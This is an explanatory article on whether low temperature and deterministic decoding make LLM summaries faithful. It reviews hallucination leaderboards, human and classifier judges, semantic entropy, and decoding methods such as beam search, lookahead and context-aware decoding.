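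Google's policy on temperature has changed quickly. It advised keeping Gemini 3 at the default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause worse results or looping, in which a model repeats itself without finishing. Roig found the same tendency in open models, where endless loops were up to 48 times as common at temperature zero as at 1.0. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* still only advised developers against changing the default. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the next version ignores any custom temperature. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* instructs developers to remove the setting from their code. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google plans to return an error in future generations if a request includes it.

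An ignored setting is easy to overlook, so an error would be safer. A company that set the temperature to zero for an older Gemini model and then switched to Gemini 3.6 Flash would still get summaries as usual and might keep calling them deterministic. The same can happen through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7.

People who paste a document into a chat app usually can't set the temperature, and they are unlikely to get the same answer twice. In *Ask Again* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions repeatedly and compared the answers to each question in pairs. Fewer than one pair in 1,000 had identical text.

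### What repeatability is good for

A repeatable error is easier to find and fix. Suppose a hospital finds that its system has turned "did not reduce attacks" into "reduced attacks", and rewrites the prompt. If the output is deterministic, one more run on the same document shows whether the new prompt removes that error. If the error appears in only 20% of runs, five correct summaries in a row are weak evidence, because the old prompt would produce five in a row 33% of the time. The hospital would need 14 correct runs in a row to be 95% confident that the error had become rarer.

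Suzuki makes a similar case for auditing. An inspector can regenerate a stored assessment and confirm that the recorded system still produces it. When the company changes a document, prompt or model, it can rerun everything and attribute any differences to that change. But Suzuki did not measure whether the assessments were right.

Other experiments show that more repeatable output is not always more accurate. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 20 questions five times each, taking a series of actions to reach each answer. At temperature zero it took the same actions every time, and at 0.7 it took an average of 2.2 different series of actions per question, but its accuracy was 75% at both settings. In Lee's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated itself more than the other models, yet 17 of its 20 plans for one patient gave too little information to tell how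 hard the strength exercises should be.

Randomness does not necessarily lower average quality either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, which has no temperature setting, three times on the same software task. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, although individual outputs varied.

### Detecting fabrication by comparing samples

Variation can also be useful, as the conflicting answers about sotorasib showed. One of Suzuki's prompts asked whether a blood glucose study had met a minimum number of meters and measurements. In five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" answers both came with quotations from the documents, and a reader who saw only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

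Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations, turns this kind of disagreement into a number. A program samples several outputs, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

p(C) is the share of the samples in group C, and the sum runs over all the groups. If seven of ten summaries state that the inhaler did not reduce attacks and three state that it did, the entropy is 0.61. An even split would give 0.69, and full agreement would give zero. A fully deterministic system always scores zero, whether the model gave the chosen wording a probability of 51% or 99%.

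The method has had less success with summaries. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested it on 171 summaries of financial texts that a language model had invented, with deliberate traps such as similar company names and nearly equal figures. They drew ten summaries of each text at temperature 1.0. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. The method's score for separating faulty summaries from sound ones was 0.504 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.492 for GPT-5.4, no better than chance.

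Part of the failure may come from how the researchers grouped the summaries. They put two summaries in the same group if a general measure of similarity rated them at least 0.90 out of 1, and two summaries that differ only in one figure or one "not" could easily score that high. A version that uses the degree of similarity instead of groups scored 0.750 for GPT-5.4, which suggests that its samples did differ in informative ways, but only 0.468 for GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing summaries one claim at a time might do better, but no method that only compares samples with each other can catch an error that appears in all of them, such as the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in larger models.

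A user who wants both a stable summary and a warning can produce one summary at temperature zero and sample ten more at 1.0 for comparison. Checking the token probabilities of a single summary takes less computation, if the provider reveals them. Pawar and colleagues tried a score based on token probabilities, averaged over the ten samples, and it reached only 0.611 and 0.560 on the financial summaries for the two models.

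The accidental variation at temperature zero is a weak substitute for sampling. *Place Matters* (2025) asked three models each of its legal questions ten times at temperature zero and used the number of identical answers as a possible sign of reliability. But rounding can change the model's choice only when the options are almost exactly tied. If a model gives "but" a probability of 60% and "and" 40%, ten runs at temperature zero will almost certainly all contain "but", while ten samples at temperature 1 would include both words more than 99% of the time.

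## How is faithfulness measured, and how often do models fail at temperature zero?

A developer can test whether a system is repeatable by running it twice and comparing the texts. Checking faithfulness is harder because it requires comparing the summary's claims with the source. Researchers use people, trained classifiers or other language models to do this, and all of them make mistakes.

### From claims to an error rate

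Detailed checks usually split a summary into short claims, compare each claim with the source and combine the results. Suppose a model summarises the inhaler trial like this: "In an eight-week trial of adults with mild asthma, the inhaler reduced night-time coughing and attacks. Two participants left because of a racing heartbeat."

| Claim | Compared with the source |
|---|---|
| The trial lasted eight weeks. | Supported |
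| The participants were adults with mild asthma. | Supported |
| The inhaler reduced night-time coughing. | Supported |
| The inhaler reduced attacks. | Contradicted |
| Two participants left because of a racing heartbeat. | Supported |

Four of the five claims have support, so a metric that averages over claims gives the summary a score of 80%. On many leaderboards, a summary fails if it contains any hallucination, so this one would fail. The choice of metric can greatly change the result. If 100 summaries make five claims each, and 20 of the summaries contain one wrong claim, then 4% of the claims are wrong but 20% of the summaries fail.

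Counting a whole summary as a failure if any claim is wrong also penalises longer summaries. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with five claims has a 4.9% chance of failing and one with 15 claims has a 14% chance.

Splitting a summary into claims can also hide errors. If the source is about adults with mild asthma, the summary might say "In people with asthma, the inhaler reduces coughing". If the program extracts only "The inhaler reduces coughing", the claim passes, even though the summary applied the finding to everyone with asthma.

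### Human annotators

Developers test automatic metrics against human judgements, but people don't always agree. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) recruited crowd workers to compare human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, without knowing who or what had written it. The researchers monitored agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and required at least 0.7.

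The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers. A summary that reads well is therefore not necessarily faithful.

Some disagreements arise because the case itself is unclear. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of model-written summaries in which people marked the hallucinations, labels these cases separately. A questionable case is one that some people would call a hallucination and others would not. A benign case is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept it. An unwanted hallucination either contradicts the source (intrinsic) or adds something that is neither factual nor inferable from the source (extrinsic).

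In the inhaler example, "two participants left because of heart problems" might be questionable, because people could disagree about whether a racing heartbeat is a heart problem. Adding that some asthma drugs are known to speed up the heart would be benign. "The inhaler reduced attacks" is an intrinsic hallucination. An invented recovery is an extrinsic hallucination.

The measured rate also depends on how annotators' marks are combined. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to agree. Requiring only one would have given the same rate or a higher one.

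### Classifiers trained on entailment

One text entails another if the second follows from the first. "It did not reduce asthma attacks" entails "Attacks did not fall" and contradicts "Attacks fell". Developers can train a classifier on many labelled pairs of texts, then use it to score how well a source supports a summary. The classifier doesn't generate text, so it runs quickly and takes little compute.

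The best-known example is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the software company Vectara. It scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, tested HHEM on HaluEval, a public collection of texts already labelled as hallucinated or not. They compared it with KnowHalu, a slower method that breaks the text into questions, retrieves relevant knowledge and has a language model judge the result. KnowHalu can work with the retrieved knowledge either as structured facts or as ordinary prose. These are their results on summaries, half of which were faulty:

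| Method | Faulty summaries caught | Sound summaries passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 32.2% | 79.4% | 55.8% |
| KnowHalu, structured facts | 81.0% | 43.4% | 62.2% |
| KnowHalu, prose | 68.6% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| KnowHalu (prose) combined with HHEM | 54.4% | 69.0% | 61.7% |

None of the methods did well, given that guessing would be right half the time. HHEM missed two-thirds of the faulty summaries. KnowHalu with structured facts caught most of them, but wrongly flagged more than half of the sound ones. HHEM did much better on short answers to questions, with 76.9% accuracy.

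Zhang and colleagues say HHEM performed poorly because it gives the whole summary a single score. If nine sentences are right and one is wrong, the score stays high and the summary passes. They recommend scoring each segment separately and failing the summary if any segment scores low, and report that this catches more errors.

A weak classifier can also hide the difference between a good model and a bad one. Let r be the true share of faulty summaries, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags. The measured error rate is

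m = r · s + (1 − r) · f

With HHEM's results on HaluEval, s is 32.2% and f is 20.6%. A model with a true error rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 21.8%, and one with a true rate of 30% would have a measured rate of 24.1%. The 20-point difference between the models shrinks to 2.3 points when measured. An experiment that compares two temperatures with a classifier like this one could easily miss a real effect.

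A classifier's error rates depend on the texts it scores, so these values don't apply everywhere. HHEM has flagged fewer than 1% of some models' summaries of short news articles, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged a fifth of all sound ones. A classifier therefore needs testing on material similar to what it will score.

*FaithBench* tested detectors on deliberately chosen hard cases, and they reached only about 50% accuracy. Even the best detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faulty summaries and its accuracy on sound ones, was 62%. Detectors should do better on ordinary summaries, but users most need help with the hard cases.

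### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a large language model to judge the summary, giving it the source and a set of instructions. This is more flexible than a classifier because the instructions can define what counts as an error and which errors to ignore. *LongNovel*, for example, forbids its judge to deduct points for omissions.

Model judges can favour their own text, or a summary in a certain position. Liu and colleagues used all five of their models as judges but ignored each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges ranked the human summary above a given model's 70% to 95% of the time, compared with 66% to 90% for the crowd workers, and also rated the human summaries higher on faithfulness. The judges and crowd workers therefore agreed overall that the human summaries were better, but they may have disagreed about individual summaries.

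*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, Vectara's method for making a judge more reliable. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has found.) FaithJudge gives the judge hallucinations that people have marked in other models' responses to the same article or question. The judge's verdicts then match people's notably more often than those of earlier automatic methods do. Vectara uses FaithJudge for a second leaderboard, which covers summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data.

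This approach needs human labels for each source, so it suits a benchmark, where many models summarise the same articles, but not a hospital that wants to check a summary of a new patient's record.

### Vectara's leaderboard

The largest set of published error rates at temperature zero comes from Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara sells tools that detect and correct hallucinations, and its own model ranked fifth on the list in August 2025. At that time, the leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Vectara asked each model to summarize each document using only its text, set the temperature to 0, and scored the summaries with HHEM.

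The rates ranged from 0.6% for a model from Ant Group to 29.9% for Falcon-7B, a small open model. They were 1.5% for GPT-4o, 2.0% for GPT-4.1, 4.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The list also includes GPT-5, which has no temperature setting, so Vectara's description can't be true of every model.

HHEM flagged about 0.6% of the best model's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.6% of that model's sound summaries, unless most of its summaries were faulty. If HHEM wrongly flagged sound summaries at the same rate for every model, then roughly 4% of Claude Sonnet 4's summaries contained a real error, and possibly more, because HHEM also misses some errors. The rate may differ somewhat between models, since Claude's summaries were longer than those of the best models and HHEM may treat long summaries differently.

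Length doesn't explain the ranking by itself. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the longest summaries, averaging 202 words, and had a rate of 16.1%, while Flan-T5-large wrote the shortest, averaging 21 words, and had a rate of 18.3%.

By late 2025 the leading models all scored near the top, so Vectara replaced the documents. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. Just over half are complex texts, such as a passage from a technical manual about how a chip starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private. The new prompt limits summaries to 20% of the original's length and includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."

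Error rates rose sharply for some models and hardly at all for others.

| Model | Older documents, August 2025 | Newer documents, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% (the lowest) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning effort, 4.9% with minimal | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Over 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. Longer and more complex articles generally led to more errors. A developer who tests a system on short news articles and then uses it on long contracts should therefore expect a higher error rate than in the test.

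Vectara didn't mention a temperature when it announced the new set, so the older results are better evidence about temperature zero. Models have changed since both lists came out, so the percentages are better read as a record of past performance than as a guide to choosing a model now.

Several of the models with high rates on the new documents are reasoning models. Vectara had already noticed this pattern with DeepSeek, and in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* it asked whether reasoning was to blame for R1's rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The August 2025 list doesn't support a general rule that reasoning raises the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with reasoning (4.5%) as without it (4.4%), and GPT-5 made fewer errors when it reasoned more.

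On both versions of the leaderboard, models sometimes refuse to summarise an article. On the new one, Vectara calculates each model's failure rate only from the articles it did summarise, and also publishes the share of articles it summarised. A model that fails on 5% of 80 easy articles and 40% of 20 hard ones has a failure rate of 12% if it summarises everything. If it refuses the hard articles, its rate falls to 5%, although its summaries have not improved.

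### Other benchmarks

FaithBench is useful evidence about temperature zero because its summaries came from Vectara's older leaderboard. People rather than a classifier confirmed the errors. The benchmark covers ten models from eight families, and GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because FaithBench contains only short sources and difficult cases, its rates and rankings don't apply to summaries in general. LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims paired with source documents, tests hallucination detectors rather than the models that generate text.

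Google's FACTS benchmark tests several kinds of accuracy separately. Its Grounding part covers answers that must rely on a supplied document. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a Hacks/Hackers article, compares the Grounding scores with scores on factual questions that models had to answer from memory.

| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
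| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-5 when answering from memory, but slightly worse when answering from a document. Knowing a lot of facts is a different skill from sticking to a source. These scores aren't evidence about temperature zero, because GPT-5 has no temperature setting.

Some benchmarks set the temperature according to the popular belief that a low temperature makes answers more faithful. The *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*, from kluster.ai, uses temperature 0 to keep answers grounded when models answer from a document, and temperature 1 to get natural, fluent text when they answer general questions without one. A difference between the two sets of results could come from the temperature, the document or the type of question, so the leaderboard can't show whether the low temperature helped.

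### What the error rates show about temperature zero

The leaderboard refutes the strongest of the three claims about temperature zero, that it stops models from making unsupported statements. Even good models make them when summarizing short, simple news articles, which should be the easiest case. One confirmed error would be enough to refute the claim, and FaithBench's annotators confirmed many. Roig also reported fabrication rates of over 20% at temperature zero.

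The rates do not show whether temperature zero reduces errors, because Vectara published no second run at a higher temperature. A model with an error rate of 4% at temperature zero might have had 8% at a temperature of 1, or 3%.

In the earlier calculation with two example summaries, greedy decoding added errors to one and removed more than half of the errors in the other, but neither effect was visible in the greedy column alone.

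The rates on the older leaderboard varied by a factor of 50 between models under nominally the same setting, so the choice of model can matter a great deal. Temperature may still matter for any given model.

### Does added knowledge count as an error?

Critics such as Liu and colleagues argue that these benchmarks, which check summaries only against the source, penalize models, and especially people, for adding helpful facts. If a journalist explains a technical term and the explanation isn't in the document, the checker will treat it as made up. Liu and colleagues argue that human writers add such context deliberately, while models more often make things up, so the checkers understate the advantage of human summaries.

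Their evidence comes from SciNews, a set of science texts whose prompt invites the writer to explain specialist terms. When the researchers checked summaries only against the source, the human ones scored below the average of the five models. The human scores recovered once the researchers checked the claims against outside knowledge. The objection is therefore right about at least one kind of summary, and some of the errors counted on a leaderboard may be harmless additions.

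The objection is weaker when the instructions forbid additions. Vectara's new prompt forbids them, as did the prompts for the other four datasets in Liu and colleagues' study, where the human summaries did not score below the models' average. A model that adds a true fact after being told not to has still failed to follow the instruction. Readers also can't tell a true addition from a false one without looking it up, and may wrongly believe the source said it. For example, a doctor who reads in a discharge summary that a patient takes a common drug for their condition needs to know whether the record says so.

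Benign additions can't account for all the errors. When Liu and colleagues checked claims against outside knowledge using four different methods, the models' summaries still scored 0.04 to 0.13 lower on average than the human ones. It is best to report benign additions separately from other errors, as FaithBench does, because a single hallucination rate doesn't distinguish explaining a term from inventing a side effect.

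### The copying loophole

A summary can get a perfect faithfulness score and still be useless. The easiest way is to copy the source word for word, since the source then supports every statement. Vectara agrees in its leaderboard's FAQ that a model that only copied and pasted would have no hallucinations. It says it measures factual consistency, not summary quality, and advises against using the score on its own.

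A summary can also score well by saying very little. The single sentence "In an eight-week trial of adults with mild asthma, the new inhaler reduced night-time coughing" would score perfectly, although it leaves out that the inhaler had no effect on attacks and that two people left the trial.

Vectara has partly closed the loophole by removing very short answers from the older results, publishing the average length of summaries, and now limiting summaries to a fifth of the source's length. A model could still pass by copying the first fifth of every article, unless the classifier made a mistake. Most of these scores don't count omissions, although some benchmarks do check for them.

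The leading models' summaries stay closer to the source than human ones do, though they aren't simply copies. Liu and colleagues found that the models follow the order of the source more closely and shorten it less. The models' summaries were also rated lower on informativeness, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

Experiments that compare temperatures need to report length, copying and missing content alongside the error rate. If a lower temperature led a model to write shorter summaries or copy more of the source, its faithfulness score could rise even though readers learned less.

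## Do the errors come from the decoder or from the model?

Researchers can trace errors in summaries by changing either the decoder or the model and keeping the other fixed. Any difference in the number of errors then comes from the part they changed. Most of these experiments used older or smaller models than the ones people now rely on.

### One model, three decoders

Wan and colleagues ran the most direct test of the decoder. They used two versions of BART-large, a model with 406 million parameters. One was trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose human-written summaries often add outside information. The other was trained on CNN/DM, which pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with summaries of several sentences. Each version summarised articles from its own dataset using greedy decoding, beam search with ten candidates, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9.

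Online workers then checked 200 summaries per decoder from each collection against the articles. Three workers rated each summary, and the majority decided whether it had a major error, a minor error or none. For example, placing a fire in the wrong city counted as a major error, and misspelling a name counted as a minor one.

| Decoder | XSum: no error | XSum: major error | CNN/DM: no error | CNN/DM: major error |
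|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0% | 55.0% | 81.5% | 8.0% |
| Greedy | 45.0% | 43.0% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 0.0% |

On XSum, 68% of the sampled summaries had an error, compared with 55% of the greedy ones. Greedy decoding therefore reduced the share of faulty summaries by 13 points, or about a fifth, but more than half still had errors even with no randomness in the decoding. On CNN/DM, the share fell from 18.5% to 7.5%, a similar drop in points (11) but a much larger proportional one, about three-fifths.

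Removing the randomness fixed most of the errors on one collection but few on the other, XSum, although both models had the same design and size. The XSum model was trained on summaries full of unsupported details, so many of its errors probably came from its training.

These differences are net figures, so greedy decoding may have fixed more than 13 points of error on XSum and added some new errors, as it did in the invented summary A. The samples are also small. If the 200 summaries from each decoder were independent samples, the true gap could be from about 4 to 22 points on XSum and from about 5 to 17 on CNN/DM. The workers' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.57 on XSum and 0.63 on CNN/DM, below the 0.7 that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* required.

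### A problem with the sampling results

Wan and colleagues also scored the decoders automatically, at several values of p and with a second model, PEGASUS, which has 568 million parameters. One of their four faithfulness metrics, DAE, checks the grammatical links between the words of a summary and counts a sentence as faulty if one or more of those links are unsupported by the article. The table shows the error rates measured with DAE.

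| Decoder | BART, CNN/DM | PEGASUS, XSum | BART, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.2% | 68.3% | 65.4% |
| Sampling, p = 0.1 | 8.2% | 68.3% | 76.1% |
| Sampling, p = 0.5 | 10.1% | 70.1% | 75.3% |
| Sampling, p = 0.7 | 12.6% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Sampling, p = 0.9 | 21.6% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

At p = 0.1, sampling should give almost the same text as greedy decoding, because the decoder can draw only the top token when that token has a probability of at least 10%, which it nearly always does. The first two columns show this, and their error rates rise steadily as p increases.

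In the last column, BART's error rate on XSum is about 76% at every value of p, even at 0.1, where it should be close to the greedy rate of 65.4%. The p setting may have had no effect in those runs, in which case the sampled summaries that the workers rated may not have come from p = 0.9 either. The 13-point gap on XSum may therefore be too large or too small for p = 0.9. On DAE, PEGASUS had a smaller gap between greedy decoding and p = 0.9 than BART did (7.9 points against 10.9), but in the same direction.

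In the other columns, errors rose steadily with randomness, which gives the popular advice limited support for these models. On CNN/DM, most of the improvement came from lowering p from 0.9 to 0.7, and lowering it below 0.3 gained almost nothing. BART and PEGASUS are much older than current language models, so temperature needs to be tested separately on the newer models.

### Two deterministic decoders can disagree

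Beam search and greedy decoding are both deterministic, but on CNN/DM, 7.5% of summaries were faulty with greedy decoding and 2.0% with beam search, which made no major errors. The model was capable of writing the better summaries, but greedy decoding missed them, probably because it chose each word before evaluating what could follow.

On CNN/DM, the error rate measured by DAE fell steadily as the beam grew, from 8.2% with greedy decoding to 5.8% with two candidates, 4.1% with four and 3.3% with ten. On XSum, it fell only from 65.4% to 63.5%, and the workers found slightly more errors with beam search than with greedy decoding, though that 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

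A user who sets the temperature to zero therefore gets the weaker of these two decoders on CNN/DM. Beam search takes more computation because it extends several texts at once, and many commercial services don't offer it.

### Better summaries lower in the list

Wan and colleagues compared the score of the model's top-ranked summary on each faithfulness metric with the best score anywhere in the beam search list. Longer lists contained more faithful summaries, but the top-ranked summary hardly improved.

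Suppose a beam search returns ten summaries of the inhaler report. The top four say that the inhaler reduced attacks, and the fifth correctly says it didn't. A larger beam is more likely to include a correct summary, but the user still gets the top-ranked one, which is wrong. The error comes from how the model ranks its summaries, so a more thorough search for probable text can't fix it.

The highest of ten scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even if all the summaries are equally faithful and their scores differ only by noise. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much better the hidden summaries are. A fairer test is to pick a summary with the metric and ask people whether it is more faithful.

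### Re-ranking the candidates

Wan and colleagues ran that test. They generated ten candidates with beam search, scored each one for faithfulness and returned the one with the highest score. The score combined their four metrics, with weights that they fitted to human judgements of faithfulness:

score = 0.29 · FactCC − 0.29 · DAE + 1.97 · BS-Fact + 0.94 · QuestEval − 1.91

FactCC is a classifier that predicts whether the article supports a summary. BS-Fact measures how close the summary's words are in meaning to the article's, and QuestEval compares answers to questions about the two texts. DAE has a negative weight because it counts errors. The combined score is only a rough guide. Its correlation with human judgements on a separate set of summaries was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the best single metric.

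The workers judged 49.5% of XSum summaries error-free after re-ranking, up from 43.5% before. With 200 summaries, that gain is small enough to be chance. On CNN/DM, where few summaries had errors to begin with, the share rose from 98.0% to 98.5%. The automatic metrics improved much more on XSum. The error rate measured by DAE fell from 63.5% to 51.5%, and the share that passed FactCC rose from 23.0% to 40.1%. But both metrics are part of the score used to pick the summaries, so they were bound to improve.

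Re-ranking can even make the chosen summaries less faithful if the metric is poor. Wan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that re-ranked summaries with classifiers trained on entailment. The best classifier increased the number of unfaithful top-ranked summaries by 3%.

### Looking ahead

Re-ranking can only choose from summaries that beam search has already found. Wan and colleagues' other method, lookahead, doesn't have this limit, because it drafts the rest of the summary before choosing each word. It considers the five most probable next tokens and scores each one by the formula

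score = log P + w · h

P is the model's probability for the summary up to and including that token, h is the faithfulness score of the finished draft, and w is the weight given to faithfulness. Wan and colleagues used BS-Fact for h and tuned w to 25 on CNN/DM and 55 on XSum.

Suppose the summary has reached "The inhaler reduced coughing", and the model gives "and" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.3. The logarithms are −0.51 and −1.20, so "and" leads by 0.69. The draft that follows "and" gets a faithfulness score of 0.90, and the draft that follows "but" gets 0.93. With w at 55, the difference of 0.03 adds 1.65 to the lead of "but", which exceeds 0.69, so "but" wins. Lowering the temperature can't reorder tokens.

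The drafts have to be complete. When Wan and colleagues used greedy decoding on XSum and scored only the unfinished summary, the error rate measured by DAE was 64.1%, barely better than the 65.4% of plain greedy decoding. Scoring full drafts lowered it to 60.5%. If the summary so far reads "The inhaler reduced coughing and", a metric can't detect an error that comes later in the sentence.

Combined with beam search, lookahead gave the best results in the human ratings.

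| Decoder | XSum: no error | CNN/DM: no error | XSum: informativeness | CNN/DM: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0% | 81.5% | −20.5 | −23.8 |
| Greedy | 45.0% | 92.5% | 3.0 | −8.2 |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 98.0% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Beam search with re-ranking | 49.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 98.5% | 17.7 | 31.0 |

For the informativeness scores, workers saw five summaries of the same article, one from each decoder, and picked the most and least informative. A decoder's score is the percentage of times workers picked its summary as most informative minus the percentage of times they picked it as least informative.

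On XSum, lookahead beat plain beam search by 13 points, the same as the measured gap between sampling and greedy decoding. Steering the decoder towards the source helped about as much as removing the randomness, but 43.5% of the lookahead summaries still had an error. Lookahead with BART can only choose among words that BART considers fairly probable, and the metric that guides it is imperfect.

The method is slow. On XSum, a summary took 0.39 seconds with greedy decoding, 0.77 with re-ranking and 3.00 with lookahead. The decoder drafts a complete ending for every candidate word, then discards most of the endings.

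Lookahead also copied more. On the 200 XSum articles, it produced 30% more error-free summaries than beam search and scored 7% lower on a measure of how far summaries depart from the article's wording. Copying therefore explains part of the gain but probably not most of it. The workers also found the lookahead summaries the most informative, which suggests that the decoder did not become faithful by writing less. But their agreement on informativeness was low, with an alpha of 0.32 on XSum and 0.22 on CNN/DM.

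### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Re-ranking and lookahead need an outside metric to judge faithfulness. Context-aware decoding, or CAD, uses only the model itself. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each new token, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. The run without the source shows what the model would expect from its training alone. CAD then favours the tokens that the source made more likely:

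new score = (1 + α) · (score with the source) − α · (score without the source)

The softmax turns the new scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability given the source by (p_with / p_without)^α, then rescaling the results to add up to one. If α is zero, CAD is ordinary decoding, and a larger α removes more of the model's prior expectations.

In the inhaler example, a model that expects asthma drugs to reduce both coughing and attacks might give these probabilities after "The inhaler reduced coughing":

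| Next word | With the source | Without the source | CAD, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 55% | 80% | 40% |
| but | 45% | 20% | 60% |

Even with the report in the prompt, the model gives "and" a slightly higher probability than "but", so greedy decoding picks "and" and produces the negation flip. However, the report more than doubles the probability of "but", from 20% to 45%. CAD multiplies that 45% by 1.5, the square root of 2.25, and multiplies the 55% for "and" by 0.83, the square root of 0.69. This puts "but" ahead, so greedy decoding with CAD picks the right word.

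Shi and colleagues tested CAD on XSum and CNN/DM with eight models from four families, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They scored the summaries with FactKB, a classifier that gives higher scores to more factually consistent text. CAD improved the score in every case. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The score for its larger version rose from 90.4 to 93.1 on CNN/DM and from 29.8 to 35.0 on XSum.

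The ordinary and CAD summaries both came from nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, so the experiment doesn't show that CAD beats greedy decoding. Part of the gain may have come from reduced randomness. If the model scored all tokens equally without the source, CAD with α = 0.5 would multiply the scores it gives with the source by 1.5, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.67.

Shi and colleagues' question-answering tests don't have this problem, because they used greedy decoding both with and without CAD. In one test, the dataset's creators had replaced the answer in each document with a random name. A model that relied on the document would give the new name instead of the original answer from its memory. The table shows how often the models gave the new name, with α at 1.

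| Model | Replaced answer: greedy | Replaced answer: greedy with CAD | Original answer: greedy | Original answer: greedy with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 9.6% | 37.7% | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-Neo, 20 billion | 16.1% | 36.8% | 22.8% | 32.1% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 73.0% | 77.1% | 85.5% | 82.5% |

LLaMA gave the substituted answer less than a tenth of the time with greedy decoding alone, and almost four times as often with CAD. The model's scores contained the right information, but greedy decoding alone did not use it. LLaMA often missed the original answers too, so its failures had more than one cause. Larger models in the OPT family gained more from CAD on these conflicts, which suggests that they relied more on their memory.

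CAD can also do harm. The FLAN-T5 models got slightly worse when the document contained the original answer, possibly because they had already trained on those questions and what they had memorised was useful. The formula penalises any word the model already gives a high probability without the source, including correct ones. If the correct word "but" has a probability of 90% without the source and 60% with it, and a single wrong word has the rest, CAD at α = 0.5 cuts "but" to 38% and greedy decoding picks the wrong word.

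### A newer version of context-aware decoding

CAD uses the same α for every word. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, let it vary. They also add a third run of the model, in which the prompt contains only the article's key sentences, chosen by a separate program. The new score for each token is

(1 + a) · (b · score with the full source + c · score with the key sentences) − a · (score without the source)

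where b and c add up to one. A small extra network sets a, b and c afresh for every token. It learns by trial and error, receiving a reward for summaries that resemble the human ones and score well on FactKB. The language model itself doesn't change.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues used the same inference settings for ordinary decoding, CAD and SARA. The table shows some of their FactKB scores. WikiHow is a collection of how-to articles, and NYT50 comes from *The New York Times*.

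| Model and collection | Ordinary decoding | CAD | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, CNN/DM | 70.5 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, CNN/DM | 91.3 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Mistral Instruct, CNN/DM | 90.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| Mistral Instruct, WikiHow | 69.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Mistral Instruct, NYT50 | 84.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |

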